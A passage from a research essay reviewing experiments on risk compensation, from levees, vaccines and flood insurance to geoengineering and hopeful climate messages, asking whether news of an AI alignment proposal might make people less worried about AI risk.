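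Careful wording may prevent some of the effect. *A call for caution regarding infection‐acquired COVID‐19 immunity* reports two studies on "immunity passports", documents for people who have recovered from the virus. In the second, people who saw a message labelled "Immunity" planned less social distancing than a control group (average scores of 3.70 and 3.98, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations). A version labelled "Cautious" produced no drop (4.01). Neither message changed plans for hand washing and similar precautions.

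### How much do people compensate?

Risk compensation in health is often smaller than people fear. When vaccines against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cancer, came into use, some parents and politicians worried that vaccinated teenagers would take more sexual risks. Comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated girls have generally not found such an increase. Fear of HPV probably never restrained teenagers, and those who are vaccinated still have other reasons to be careful.

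The evidence on pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that prevents HIV infection, is more mixed. Early trials found no general increase in risky sex, but people in those trials didn't know whether they had the drug or a placebo, so they had little reason to feel protected. Later studies of gay and bisexual men who knew they were taking PrEP found some decline in condom use. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since PrEP gives strong protection against HIV, though it doesn't prevent other infections.

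### The levee effect

The best-known example from disasters concerns levees, the embankments that keep rivers off the surrounding land. The American geographer Gilbert White described the problem in the 1940s. A levee stops the frequent small floods, so people begin to feel safe on the land behind it and build houses and businesses there. They have more to lose, so they ask for bigger levees. When a flood exceeds what the levee can hold, it does more damage than it would have done to the emptier floodplain.

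In *A Flood of Construction*, the economists Georgic and Klaiber (2022) compared areas with new levees to areas without them and found that a levee raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect faded but lasted for decades. But *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* found that legislation in the United States had reversed the acceleration in floodplain development associated with levees.

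An invented example shows how extra building changes the risk. Suppose ten houses stand on a floodplain, a flood comes once in twenty years on average, and each flood does $100,000 of damage to every house. The average loss is $50,000 a year. A levee that holds back all but a one-in-200-year flood cuts this to $5,000. If five more houses then go up, the average loss rises to $7,500, still far below the original $50,000. But the rare flood now does $1.5 million of damage instead of $1 million. If the levee bursts and this doubles the damage to each house, the total is $3 million.

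With these numbers, the levee would increase average losses only if the number of houses grew more than tenfold, or more than fivefold if a burst levee doubles the damage. People can therefore take more risk in response to a protection and still be safer on average, while exposing themselves to a worse catastrophe. A study led by UC Davis found that levees in one district on the Mississippi prevented $51 million of flood damage a year, but that when levees fail, the long-term harm can be far greater than if nobody had built them.

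None of this shows that people behind levees misjudge the danger, although some certainly do. Ludy and Kondolf describe new developments in California that attract people to land that residents see as "protected", although a large enough flood would still cover it. Almost half of the residents they surveyed underestimated what a flood would do to their homes. But well-informed people might build there too. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued in 1977 that if people know the government will protect any houses on a floodplain, it is rational for them to build there, even when everyone would be better off if the land had stayed empty.

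Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, applied this argument to the levees that followed the US Flood Control Act of 1936, which came to protect 5% of the country's land. House prices rose in protected areas relative to unprotected ones, but population density rose or fell depending on the method used. In their simulations, a government that couldn't commit to a long-term plan built a much larger system than one that could, and drew three to four times as many people into the floodplain. If they are right, people respond to levees they expect to be built as well as to existing ones.

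### Trust in flood defences

Surveys come closer to measuring how safe people feel. Terpstra (2011), in *Emotions, Trust, and Perceived Risk*, surveyed 1,071 people in three parts of the Netherlands, which depends on flood defences. Those with more trust in the defences thought a flood was less likely and felt less dread about it. Both were associated with weaker intentions to prepare.

Terpstra used a statistical model that assumes trust comes first, then perceived risk, then intentions. The model can test whether the data fit that order, but it can't rule out another one. People who have already decided not to prepare may find it comforting to trust the dikes. Good defences could also explain the whole pattern, because people behind a strong dike have reason to trust it, to expect few floods and not to buy sandbags. Researchers would have to change people's trust without changing the dike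 to learn whether trust itself makes them careless.

Asking people for their reasons provides slightly more evidence. Households in an Italian survey named nearby protection works as one of their three main reasons for taking no measures of their own, although these explanations may be partly excuses. Across research on floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards, trust in authorities and personal experience seem to influence perceived risk more than age or education does. But people who see a high risk often fail to prepare, so even if trust lowers perceived risk, it could have only a slight effect on preparation.

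A newer Dutch comparison is only weak evidence that people relax when they think protection is someone else's job. In *It's not just risk—it's responsibility*, Sirenko and Filatova (2026) found that the share of people who planned to protect their homes fell by 11.6 percentage points between 2020 and 2023, despite a major flood in 2021. They also report a 12-point shift towards holding the government responsible over the same period. But the two surveys had different respondents and asked about responsibility in different ways. When Sirenko and Filatova put the answers on a common scale, the government's average share of responsibility barely differed, at 66.6% and 65.5%. Holding a government responsible is also different from trusting it to deal with the danger (proxy efficacy), and many people hold it responsible because they think it is doing badly.

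### Experiments that found no complacency

Giving people a reason to trust their *own* precautions has had better results. Kievik and Gutteling (2011), in *Yes, we can*, invited people in low-lying parts of the Netherlands to complete an online questionnaire. It appeared to calculate each person's flood risk, showing a turning hourglass for ten seconds, but it randomly told them that they were in either the most or the least vulnerable tenth of people in flood-prone areas. All 726 participants then read a newspaper article about what the government does to prevent floods and what citizens can do to prepare. Half of them read a version that also assured them that citizens' preparations were easy and effective.

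| | Standard article | Article with efficacy sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Told their risk was low | 2.78 | 3.51 |
| Told their risk was high | 3.20 | 3.86 |

The table shows average intentions to prepare, on a scale from 1 to 5. The extra sentences raised these intentions by around 0.7 standard deviations, whether or not people believed they were at high risk. The added text didn't make floods seem less dangerous. Readers of the longer article rated the risk very slightly higher, but about half of that difference arose because more of them had also received the high-risk message.

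The experiment can't show whether people relax when the authorities protect them, because both articles described the government's work. A later field experiment in a coastal city in Mozambique involved officials more directly. Leeffers (2022), in *Preparing for Urban Floods in Mozambique*, showed households a video in which public officials explained flood risk and how to prepare. The video raised both awareness and the intention to prepare. This suggests that officials can ask for people's help without making them less careful, though the video offered advice rather than a finished flood wall.

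In *Insurance and the demand for adaptation*, Burlig, Dar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of actually providing protection by giving farmers in some of 300 flood-prone Indian villages free flood insurance for two years. They then measured how much the farmers would pay for seeds that survive flooding. The insurance did not make farmers less willing to pay for this protection, although economists have long worried that cheap insurance discourages people from protecting themselves. In the second year, insured farmers would pay slightly more for flood-tolerant seeds, relative to ordinary high-yield seeds, than uninsured farmers would. The difference was 2.7% of what uninsured farmers would pay for the flood-tolerant seeds.

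Burlig and colleagues' explanation is that the effect depends on whether farmers think the two protections cover the same disasters. A farmer who buys special seeds may still lose both the crop and the money spent on the seeds in an extreme flood. Insurance that pays out after extreme floods makes the purchase less risky. But if the farmer believes the seeds would survive such a flood anyway, the insurance mostly duplicates their protection. Consistent with this explanation, the effect was 47% larger than average among the third of farmers with the least faith in the seeds, and absent among the third with the most.

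Insurance did, however, lead the farmers to make riskier investments in their farms, which is partly its purpose. Other studies of disasters also give mixed results. *An experimental study of charity hazard* (2019) found that the prospect of government compensation reduced demand for flood insurance, as one would expect when both cover the same loss. By contrast, *Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) found in a laboratory game that insured people's neglect of precautions is less of a problem when disasters are unlikely.

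News of a protection can even increase support for further policy. In *Disaster Aid and Support for Mandatory Insurance*, Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,000 people after floods killed more than 180 in Germany in 2021. They told some respondents that the state would cover up to 80% of victims' uninsured losses, which made those respondents almost 4% more likely to support compulsory flood insurance. These respondents thought it unfair that taxpayers should pay and saw insurance as the fairer solution, rather than concluding that the state had solved the problem.

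### Which of these does an alignment proposal resemble?

The cases differ in who carries out the remedy and how far along it is.

| Remedy | Who carries it out | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and debt remedies (Bolton and colleagues) | The person at risk | On sale | Smokers and debtors saw less risk and planned to take more of it |
| COVID-19 vaccine (Andersson and colleagues) | Scientists and governments, then the patient | Tested, weeks away | People planned fewer precautions |
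| Levees (Georgic and Klaiber) | Government | Already built | People built more homes behind them |
| Household flood precautions (Kievik and Gutteling) | The person at risk | Available | People planned to prepare more and saw no less risk |
| Flood insurance (Burlig and colleagues) | An outside organisation | In place, at first untrusted | No change in the first year; later, more demand for protective seeds and more risky investment |

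A published but untested alignment proposal most resembles the vaccine news, because experts would have to carry it out and the public can only wait. But the vaccines had passed large trials and were about to arrive. A fairer comparison would be a report in spring 2020 that a laboratory had a promising idea for a vaccine, and Andersson and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

The insurance experiment did include an unproven promise, because in the first year farmers had no experience of the insurance. That year they changed neither their investments nor what they would pay for seeds. Their behaviour changed only after heavy flooding led to payouts for 82% of insured farmers. They seem to have ignored the protection until they had seen it work. If the public treats alignment proposals the same way, an untested one should reassure very few people. Magazine readers may be easier to reassure,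 though, because they have less reason to be sceptical than farmers with a harvest at stake.

The formula for overall risk gives a rough idea of how much weaker the effect might be. A vaccine that is 90% effective and almost certain to arrive removes about 90% of the risk, while the alignment method in the earlier example removes only 20%. If reassurance shrank in proportion, the fall of 0.19 standard deviations in the Swedish study would become about 0.04. An experiment would need close to 20,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

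A small average effect could still hide a large effect on a few people. In Bolton and colleagues' experiments, remedies reassured the people who were already drawn to the risk. Few people are drawn to building dangerous AI systems, and most give up little in daily life to prevent it, so they have less need of an excuse than a smoker or someone in Sweden who was tired of staying at home. The closest equivalent to the smoker is a developer or investor who wants to go ahead with a more powerful system and would like to hear that someone has a plan for controlling it.

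## Does learning about geoengineering or carbon removal make people less worried about climate change?

Climate campaigners worry that an oil company, or a government that would rather not tax petrol, might be glad to hear about solar geoengineering or carbon removal. *Solar geoengineering* means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere. *Carbon removal* means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, with machines or by planting forests. According to *Solar Climate Intervention*, in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, some groups oppose even research on solar geoengineering because they fear it will discourage countries from cutting their emissions.

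Geoengineering and carbon removal resemble an alignment proposal more closely than nicotine gum, vaccines or levees do. They are technical ideas that only experts could carry out, the public knows little about them, and critics fear they will become an excuse for doing nothing else. The comparison is weaker for solar geoengineering, which is frightening in itself because it might disrupt rainfall or damage the ozone layer, while few people would be frightened of a new method for making AI systems honest. Carbon removal is a better match in this respect, but fewer of the experiments are about it.

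In most of these experiments, some people read about the technology and others don't. Everyone then answers questions about climate change or about policies to cut emissions. The policy questions measure the "support for action" that critics want to protect.

### Signs of reassurance

Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about carbon removal. Some read about it in general, others about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and others about burning plants for energy and capturing the carbon. All three texts made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened gave less support to policies for cutting emissions. This pattern was stronger among conservatives than among liberals. Reading about reforestation did not reduce support in this way, and it made conservatives more supportive of such policies. This study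 gives the clearest evidence of any of the climate experiments that hearing about a remedy can lower perceived risk.

The evidence on policy support is weaker, because Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found an *indirect* effect. Researchers calculate this by multiplying a text's effect on perceived threat by the association between perceived threat and support. If a text lowers perceived threat by 0.2 standard deviations, and people who are one standard deviation lower in perceived threat are 0.5 standard deviations lower in support, the indirect effect is a fall in support of 0.1 standard deviations. But the same text might raise support by 0.1 in some other way, such as by making the problem seem solvable, leaving support unchanged overall. In the experiment, positive effects did offset part of the fall in some cases. The association between threat and support is also only a correlation. The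 researchers randomly assigned who read about carbon removal, but not who felt threatened, and something like party loyalty could influence both threat and support.

The fall in perceived threat doesn't have this weakness, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups. It may also be reasonable, because a remedy that might work is a good reason to think the overall risk is smaller.

*Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation* (Raimi, Maki and colleagues, 2019) found that Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a highly optimistic description of solar geoengineering, which suggested that "we wouldn't have to do much more". A more moderate description didn't have this effect.

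### Signs of alarm

Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, measured what people did with real money. In the study, 658 Germans read a text about climate change that mentioned cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world. One group also read about the risks and benefits of spraying particles into the stratosphere. Another group instead read more about future climate change, in case reading for longer made a difference. Each person then received €10 and could spend any of it on carbon offsets and keep the rest. Each offset cost €1 and cancelled 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide.

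In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues asked 1,571 people in the United States how they would vote in a referendum on a carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. About half had first read a summary of solar geoengineering.

| | Not told about geoengineering | Told about it | Simple difference | Difference after adjustment |
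|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsets bought, out of 10 (Merk and colleagues) | 4.00 | 4.59 | +0.59 (p above 0.10) | +0.77 (p = 0.011) |
| Would vote for the carbon tax (Cherry and colleagues) | 65.5% | 68.7% | +3.2 points (p = 0.172) | +3.5 points (p = 0.040) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the text had no effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05. In both studies, the difference in the simple comparison could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for people's other answers.

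Such adjustments are good practice when researchers ask the questions before anyone reads the text, because they remove noise. Merk and colleagues adjusted for how obliged people felt to cut emissions and how effective they thought offsets were. Cherry and colleagues adjusted for whether people thought the tax would work and whether it would hurt their local economy. But both teams asked these questions afterwards, when the text could already have changed the answers. Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) criticised both studies for this in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*.

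An invented example shows how adjusting for whether people feel obliged to cut emissions can mislead researchers. Two groups of 100 people each contain 50 generous people, who buy eight offsets each, and 50 others, who buy two each. Only one group reads a text about geoengineering, and it doesn't change what anyone buys, so both groups average five offsets. Without the text, all the generous people say they feel obliged, and none of the others do. The text makes 25 of the generous people deny feeling obliged. Among people who deny it, the average is therefore two offsets without the text and four with it, because those 25 generous people are now included. Among people who do feel obliged, the average is eight in both groups. A researcher who adjusts for felt obligation will wrongly conclude that the text made people buy more.

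It's hard to know whether anything like this happened in the real studies. Cherry and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they adjusted it, which suggests that the adjustment mostly removed noise. Merk and colleagues' estimate grew by nearly a third, though part of that increase may come from the statistical model they used. Merk and colleagues also dropped 604 of the 1,262 people who completed the study, most of them for taking less than twelve minutes. One group had less to read than the others, so the same time limit may have removed different kinds of people from each group.

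Merk and colleagues also asked the people who had read about geoengineering how it had affected them, and 42% said they were now more alarmed about climate change, while only 3% said they were less alarmed. But their expectations of climate damage differed only slightly from those of the other participants, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.096). People may have been reporting how alarming the text was rather than how much it had changed their minds.

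Greater alarm about climate change didn't explain the purchases either, because people who said their alarm hadn't changed also bought more offsets. Merk and colleagues think people bought offsets to make geoengineering less likely. This fits with the rise in purchases among people who doubted the technology would work well or opposed laboratory research on it. But purchases also rose among people who accepted such research, so the explanation is far from certain.

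### Experiments that found little effect

Several other researchers found that learning about geoengineering or carbon removal neither reassured nor alarmed people. In Britain, Fairbrother (2016) found that introducing people to solar geoengineering didn't change their trust in climate science or their willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tried to fix three problems with earlier experiments. Participants who know that a study is about climate change may try to give the answer the researchers want. A text about geoengineering also reminds people of climate change, and that reminder alone could affect them. And what people say about policies may differ from what they do. None of the five earlier studies that Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo considered most relevant had dealt with all three problems.

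The researchers told 2,284 Americans that the study was about current topics, and gave everyone texts on abortion and gene editing to disguise its purpose. A third text was about solar geoengineering for some people, familiar ways to cut emissions for others, and racism for the rest. The emissions text let the researchers separate the effect of reading about geoengineering from that of being reminded about the climate. People earned a little money by answering questions about the texts and could donate it to climate charities. The researchers also recorded support for a carbon tax, plans to cut emissions, and clicks on links to climate petitions.

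Reading about geoengineering had no detectable effect. Because small or badly designed studies often miss real effects, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as the smallest one the researchers would consider important. The tests ruled out an effect that large. However, the researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two equal-sized groups, so an effect of a few hundredths of a standard deviation could still exist. The donations also involved only pennies, so they may not predict larger sacrifices.

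The team that had found reassurance in 2017 suspected that results conflicted because the effect depended on whether a text about carbon removal also described the damage climate change would do. Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Moral hazard or not?* (2022). Information about carbon removal mostly had no effect, with or without the description. The first experiment hinted that it made people very slightly less worried, but this result depended on whether the analysis adjusted for their political views. There was no sign that it made people more worried.

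Describing the damage did make climate change seem more threatening. So when a text includes both a warning and a remedy, the warning can hide the remedy's effect, as with the magazine article about Bengio.

### 340,000 Facebook users

Merk and Wagner (2024), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, used Facebook advertisements instead of surveys to study the question. The advertisements, run for a large American environmental organisation, reached about 340,000 people in three experiments. In the first, some users saw an advertisement that asked whether clean technology could help with climate change and invited them to promote "sensible policy". Others saw the same question about solar geoengineering. About the same share of each group "liked" the organisation's page.

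The results of the second experiment fit the paper's title less well. Its advertisements asked people to sign up for a newsletter. Among liberals interested in the environment, 2.06% signed up after seeing an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89% after seeing one that described solar geoengineering, warned people not to let it distract them and asked for help with cutting emissions. Three other advertisements about geoengineering or carbon removal also drew far fewer sign-ups than the one that discussed only cutting emissions. Moderates showed a similar but less reliable drop, and conservatives showed no clear change.

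This could mean that geoengineering draws people's attention away from emissions cuts, but there are other possible explanations. Two of the four advertisements asked users to help explore geoengineering or carbon removal, and people might have ignored them because they disliked the technology. Dislike of the technology can't explain the result for the other two, which asked for help with emissions cuts. But those two advertisements were longer than the plain one and opened with an unfamiliar subject, so people may have scrolled past them.

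The third experiment used almost the same messages but asked for a "like" instead, and most of the drop disappeared. Moderates responded more often to the warning about solar geoengineering (3.56%) than to the plain advertisement (2.55%). A real effect on people's concern about the climate should have shown up more consistently. The sample was large enough to detect small differences in clicks, but clicks are a poor measure of how worried people are.

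### A balanced description

Antoan and colleagues ran the most careful test of how people respond to a realistic account of solar geoengineering. They surveyed 2,509 Americans in April 2024 and registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. Everyone first read how carbon dioxide warms the planet and that past emissions will keep warming it for centuries. People also answered questions about their politics and their concern about global warming before they saw the experimental messages. The messages could not have affected these answers, so the analysis could safely adjust for them.

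The researchers then randomly assigned people to four groups. The first read nothing more. The second read that cutting emissions is essential and saw a list of steps to take. The third read that cutting emissions won't repair the atmosphere immediately, so scientists are studying other ways to cool the planet. This group then read how spraying particles into the stratosphere might help and what harm it might do. The fourth read both messages. The geoengineering text didn't specify whether the technology would replace emissions cuts or add to them.

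Many readers learned something new. About 70% of those who had read about the technique recognised it as one that some experts find promising, compared with about 20% of those who hadn't. The table compares the answers of everyone who read the geoengineering text with those of everyone who didn't.

| What people rated | Effect of the geoengineering text, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Support for eight policies to cut emissions | No reliable change |
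| How much global warming will harm them and future generations | +0.036 (p = 0.066) |
| Belief that technology can probably solve global warming without large emissions cuts | −0.144 |
| Belief that, without cuts now, the world will probably need unproven technologies with harmful consequences | +0.195 |

The third row is the most striking, because critics of geoengineering expect people who hear of a technical fix to put more faith in technical fixes. One explanation is that many people already vaguely expected somebody to invent something, and the text replaced that idea with a specific invention that had obvious drawbacks. Similarly, the listener in the earlier arithmetic had assumed that others would solve the AI problem, and raised their estimate of the overall risk on hearing the true odds. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the message about emissions cuts also reduced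 faith in a technical fix, though by less.

The rise in the fourth row is easier to explain. People had just read about an unproven technology that might do harm, so some may only have been repeating what they had read. The rise also reflects fear of the technology more than fear of climate change.

The estimates of policy support are fairly precise. People who read both messages were 0.053 standard deviations more supportive than people who read neither (p = 0.099), which implies a margin of error of about 0.06. The estimates for the other groups were also slightly positive, so a large fall in support is very unlikely. But among people who read only about geoengineering, the study could have missed a fall of 0.04, the rough guess made earlier for an alignment proposal.

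The order of the questions may also have hidden an effect. Before rating the policies, everyone had to say whether a failure to cut emissions would force the world to use harmful, unproven technologies. Even people who had read nothing about geoengineering therefore got a hint of it, which would have made the groups more alike.

Reading both messages had slightly different effects from reading about geoengineering alone. People who read only about geoengineering became more worried about global warming than people who read neither message, but those who read both did not clearly become more worried. People who read both also became more confident that emissions cuts would limit warming (+0.079), while those who read only about geoengineering became, if anything, less confident. The effect of reading about one remedy may therefore depend on which others people read about at the same time.

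The text may also have affected some people more than others. Among those who said they were barely concerned about global warming, it raised support for emissions cuts by about 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference between them and everyone else narrowly missed statistical significance. Liberals, if anything, became slightly less supportive. In Cherry and colleagues' carbon-tax study, by contrast, support rose among people with egalitarian or communitarian values, many of whom are probably liberals. Because the two experiments differ on who reacts, it is safer not to rely on either subgroup result.

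### Expecting other people to relax

Surveys measure what individuals think, but a person's willingness to act may also depend on what they expect others to do. Economists study this with games in which players can lose real money.

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline (2022) put people in groups of five. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece. A simulated disaster would destroy all the tokens unless the citizens gave up a total of 160. The fifth player, the "policymaker", couldn't contribute tokens but could use a free, harmless technology that might prevent the disaster. The policymaker learned whether the technology's chance of success was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, while the citizens learned only whether the policymaker had used it.

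*Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) reports that citizens contributed the same amount either way. Contributing was sensible. If each citizen gives 40 tokens, they all keep 60 for certain, but if they give nothing and rely on a technology that works half the time, they can expect to keep only 50. Citizens kept contributing even though they might have thought that a policymaker would use the technology only when it had a 70% or 90% chance of working, which would make relying on it worth 80 tokens on average.

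The policymakers held the technology back because they expected the citizens to relax, even though using it could only have helped. The citizens did not relax, and people in this game lost money because of the policymakers' mistake. Ordinary people seem to have similar expectations about each other. Merk and colleagues note that participants in earlier surveys and focus groups found the argument about complacency convincing and feared that geoengineering would become an excuse. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* reports that experts in informal surveys disagreed about whether solar geoengineering would slow emissions cuts or speed them up.

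Real policymakers may also become complacent, or find complacency convenient, and surveys of the public can't detect this. Olaf Corry made this objection in an online discussion of Antoan and colleagues' paper, arguing that elites, more than the public, would decide how geoengineering affects emissions cuts. He pointed out that most Americans already want faster cuts than their government is making. *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* likewise predicts that vested interests will use the technology as another reason to do too little. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey in which members of the public showed signs of complacency and experts on climate engineering did not, but experts have less to gain from delay than oil companies do.

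### When a remedy looks almost certain to work

In a second kind of game, geoengineering can itself do harm. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022), 120 students played in groups of three, and each could spend up to 100 units on preventing a disaster. Some could also use geoengineering if they hadn't prevented enough damage, but the highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group, and too much was harmful. Players with this option spent an average of 41.0 units on prevention, compared with 32.6 for those without it. They had good reason to be careful, because the groups ended up with about 25% more geoengineering than was best for them.

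In *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023) varied how likely solar geoengineering was to work. They put 104 students in groups of four and gave each group 200 tokens in total. A group that contributed 100 tokens was safe. If it contributed less, any player could use the technology on behalf of everyone. If the technology worked, the players lost nothing more, but if it failed, they lost everything they had left.

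| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 8% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 39% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8% |

A risky technology made people contribute more, probably because they wanted to stop someone else from gambling with their money. At even odds, only about 15% of players used the technology when they had the chance, but it took only one. If each of four players has a 15% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is nearly 50%.

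When the technology had a 90% chance of success, contributions fell by about 12 tokens compared with the game without it, though the fall could be due to chance. Economic theory predicts a much larger fall, because self-interested players should contribute nothing when a free technology will almost certainly save them. So even in the condition most likely to reassure people, they relied on the technology less than they reasonably could have.

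A later experiment gives firmer evidence that people's response depends on how good the remedy is. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how much of the damage geoengineering could prevent and how certain its effects were. Having the option generally led players to do more about the underlying problem, but they did significantly less as the technology became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to cut back, while those it might hurt did more.

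These results fit what Raimi and colleagues found using only written descriptions, because the optimistic one presented a remedy that would solve most of the problem. However, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo read that experiment as showing that support fell whichever description people saw, and that the size and statistical reliability of the fall depended on the wording.

Even so, the climate evidence gives more reason to worry about overselling a remedy than about mentioning it. If a text wrongly tells people that little else needs doing, those who believe it can reasonably support fewer other measures. When Antoan and colleagues described a remedy along with its limits, people's support for emissions cuts didn't fall, and they put less faith in a technical fix.

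An honest account of an alignment proposal could admit that the method is untested, might fail on more capable systems, and works only if developers adopt it. These limits give people reasons to doubt the method but not to fear it. The balanced texts about solar geoengineering gave people reasons for both doubt and fear, because they described a technology that might not solve the problem and might also do damage of its own. An experiment on alignment would need to test whether admitting a remedy's limits has the same effect when the remedy itself isn't frightening.

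## Do hopeful messages about progress raise or lower support for climate action?

Solar geoengineering is still mostly an idea, but people already use other remedies for climate change. Campaigners who are tired of gloomy messages often want to publicise this progress, but people respond differently to different kinds of good news.

"This can be solved" means a remedy exists and would work, which is a claim about response efficacy. "This is being solved" means somebody is already using the remedy successfully. "You can help to solve it" means the audience has a part to play. An alignment proposal is a message of the first kind. An AI company's announcement that it now trains all its models with the proposed method would be a message of the second kind.

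In the earlier arithmetic, a method that developers might adopt gave the listener something to campaign for. If every developer had already adopted it, the overall risk would be lower, but the listener could no longer help by campaigning for it. News that a problem is being solved can therefore lower a listener's estimates of both the risk and the value of helping, even if the listener reasons perfectly.

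### Good news about emissions

In 2014, global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news like this motivates people. They gave 431 people an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral message about how fast the world was reducing its emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made people feel less at risk from climate change, less distressed about it and less motivated to help. It also didn't make them feel more capable of dealing with the problem, although supporters of hopeful messages had predicted it would.

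This is the clearest sign in the research that hopeful messages reassure people, but it comes from comparing good news with bad news. The bad news may have alarmed people more than the good news calmed them, so the result doesn't show that good news makes people care less than hearing no news would.

Some readers may also have felt reassured because they mistook "zero growth" in emissions for "zero emissions." When emissions stop growing, the world still emits as much as it did the year before, and the planet keeps warming.

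In a separate survey of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding found that negative emotions about climate change correlated much more strongly with motivation than hope did. That may only mean that people who care a lot about the climate are also upset about it.

### A plan that could work

Fear-appeal researchers rarely compare a warning alone with the same warning plus a remedy. Feldman and Hart (2015) came close in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*. In June 2014, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed cutting carbon pollution from power plants by 30%. That month, 425 Americans each read one of four news articles. One described only the damage that climate change would do. The other three added the agency's plan and a paragraph with a hopeful claim about it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how hopeful and how fearful they had felt while reading.

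| Article | Average hope |
|---|---|
| Damage only | 3.23 |
| Damage, plan, and how easily citizens can comment on it | 3.81 |
| Damage, plan, and the agency's willingness to listen | 3.99 |
| Damage, plan, and evidence that the plan would work | 4.24 |

The last article raised hope by about 0.6 standard deviations, but none of the three changed people's overall intentions to protest, donate or contact officials. The study had only about 106 readers per article, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

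Feldman and Hart suggest that the effects of higher hope and lower fear partly cancelled out. Among political moderates, the article about a plan that would work raised hope by 0.92 points and lowered fear by 1.12. Each extra point of hope was associated with 0.32 points more willingness to act, and each extra point of fear with 0.20 more. The rise in hope therefore corresponds to a gain in willingness of 0.29 points (0.92 × 0.32) and the drop in fear to a loss of 0.22 (1.12 × 0.20), a net gain of only 0.07 points.

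These indirect effects have the same weakness as those in the carbon-removal research. People who already planned to join a protest may feel both more hope and more fear when they read about the climate.

Conservatives reacted differently. The article about an effective plan seemed to make them more fearful, which would fit the idea that people admit a danger more easily once they know of a remedy. But the question was about fear while reading the story, so some conservatives may have been reporting fear of the regulation. There were also only about 33 conservatives per article, and the simple comparison was not statistically significant.

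In a later experiment, Feldman and Hart (2018) added news photographs. Articles about climate action again raised hope and lowered fear, and both emotions were associated with more support for climate policies. The Society for Risk Analysis, in *New Study Reveals Journalists Have a Hand in Controlling Public Engagement* (2017), announced that Americans of all political views were more likely to support such policies after seeing hopeful news. That describes only part of the effect, because the articles also reduced fear, which had been raising support too.

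It is also hard to persuade people that a problem can be solved. In *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016), 1,426 people read either no article or one of six, which made encouraging or discouraging claims about citizens, the government or the policy. An article about how citizens can take political action made people more confident that they could. An article about an unresponsive government made people less confident that it would respond. The other four had little effect on beliefs. Yet from 2005 to 2011, American television news said little about what citizens could do. It more often discussed whether policies would work, which came up in about a third of climate stories.

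### People who have already done their part

People can also conclude that a problem is being solved because they are working on it themselves. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a popular movement encouraged households to save electricity. About four years later, Werfel surveyed people in Japan about that effort (*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy*, 2017). In the main survey, of about 12,000 people, half ticked off on a checklist the energy-saving steps they had taken, such as using less air conditioning. They were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax than people who hadn't seen the checklist.

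Werfel's explanation is that the checklist made people feel they had done enough. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that about 200 people from the comparison groups later filled in the checklist too, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with one very easy action had no reliable effect.

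Another result fits this explanation less well. People who ticked a box saying that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, even though agreeing with a statement saves no energy. Perhaps expressing concern also feels like a contribution. The experiment tested the effect of *remembering* past actions, because Werfel couldn't randomly assign people to save electricity. Werfel warned against applying the results to committed environmentalists who also campaign for government action.

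Later studies disagree about how common this reaction is. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* found that, among 1,846 owners of smallholdings in New Zealand, those who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home were less supportive of climate policy for farming. *Moderating spillover* concluded that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when, among other conditions, individuals rather than industry bore the policy's costs. People can easily see a carbon tax as that kind of policy, so the Japanese result may reflect resistance to taxes more than general complacency.

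### An easy policy beside a costly one

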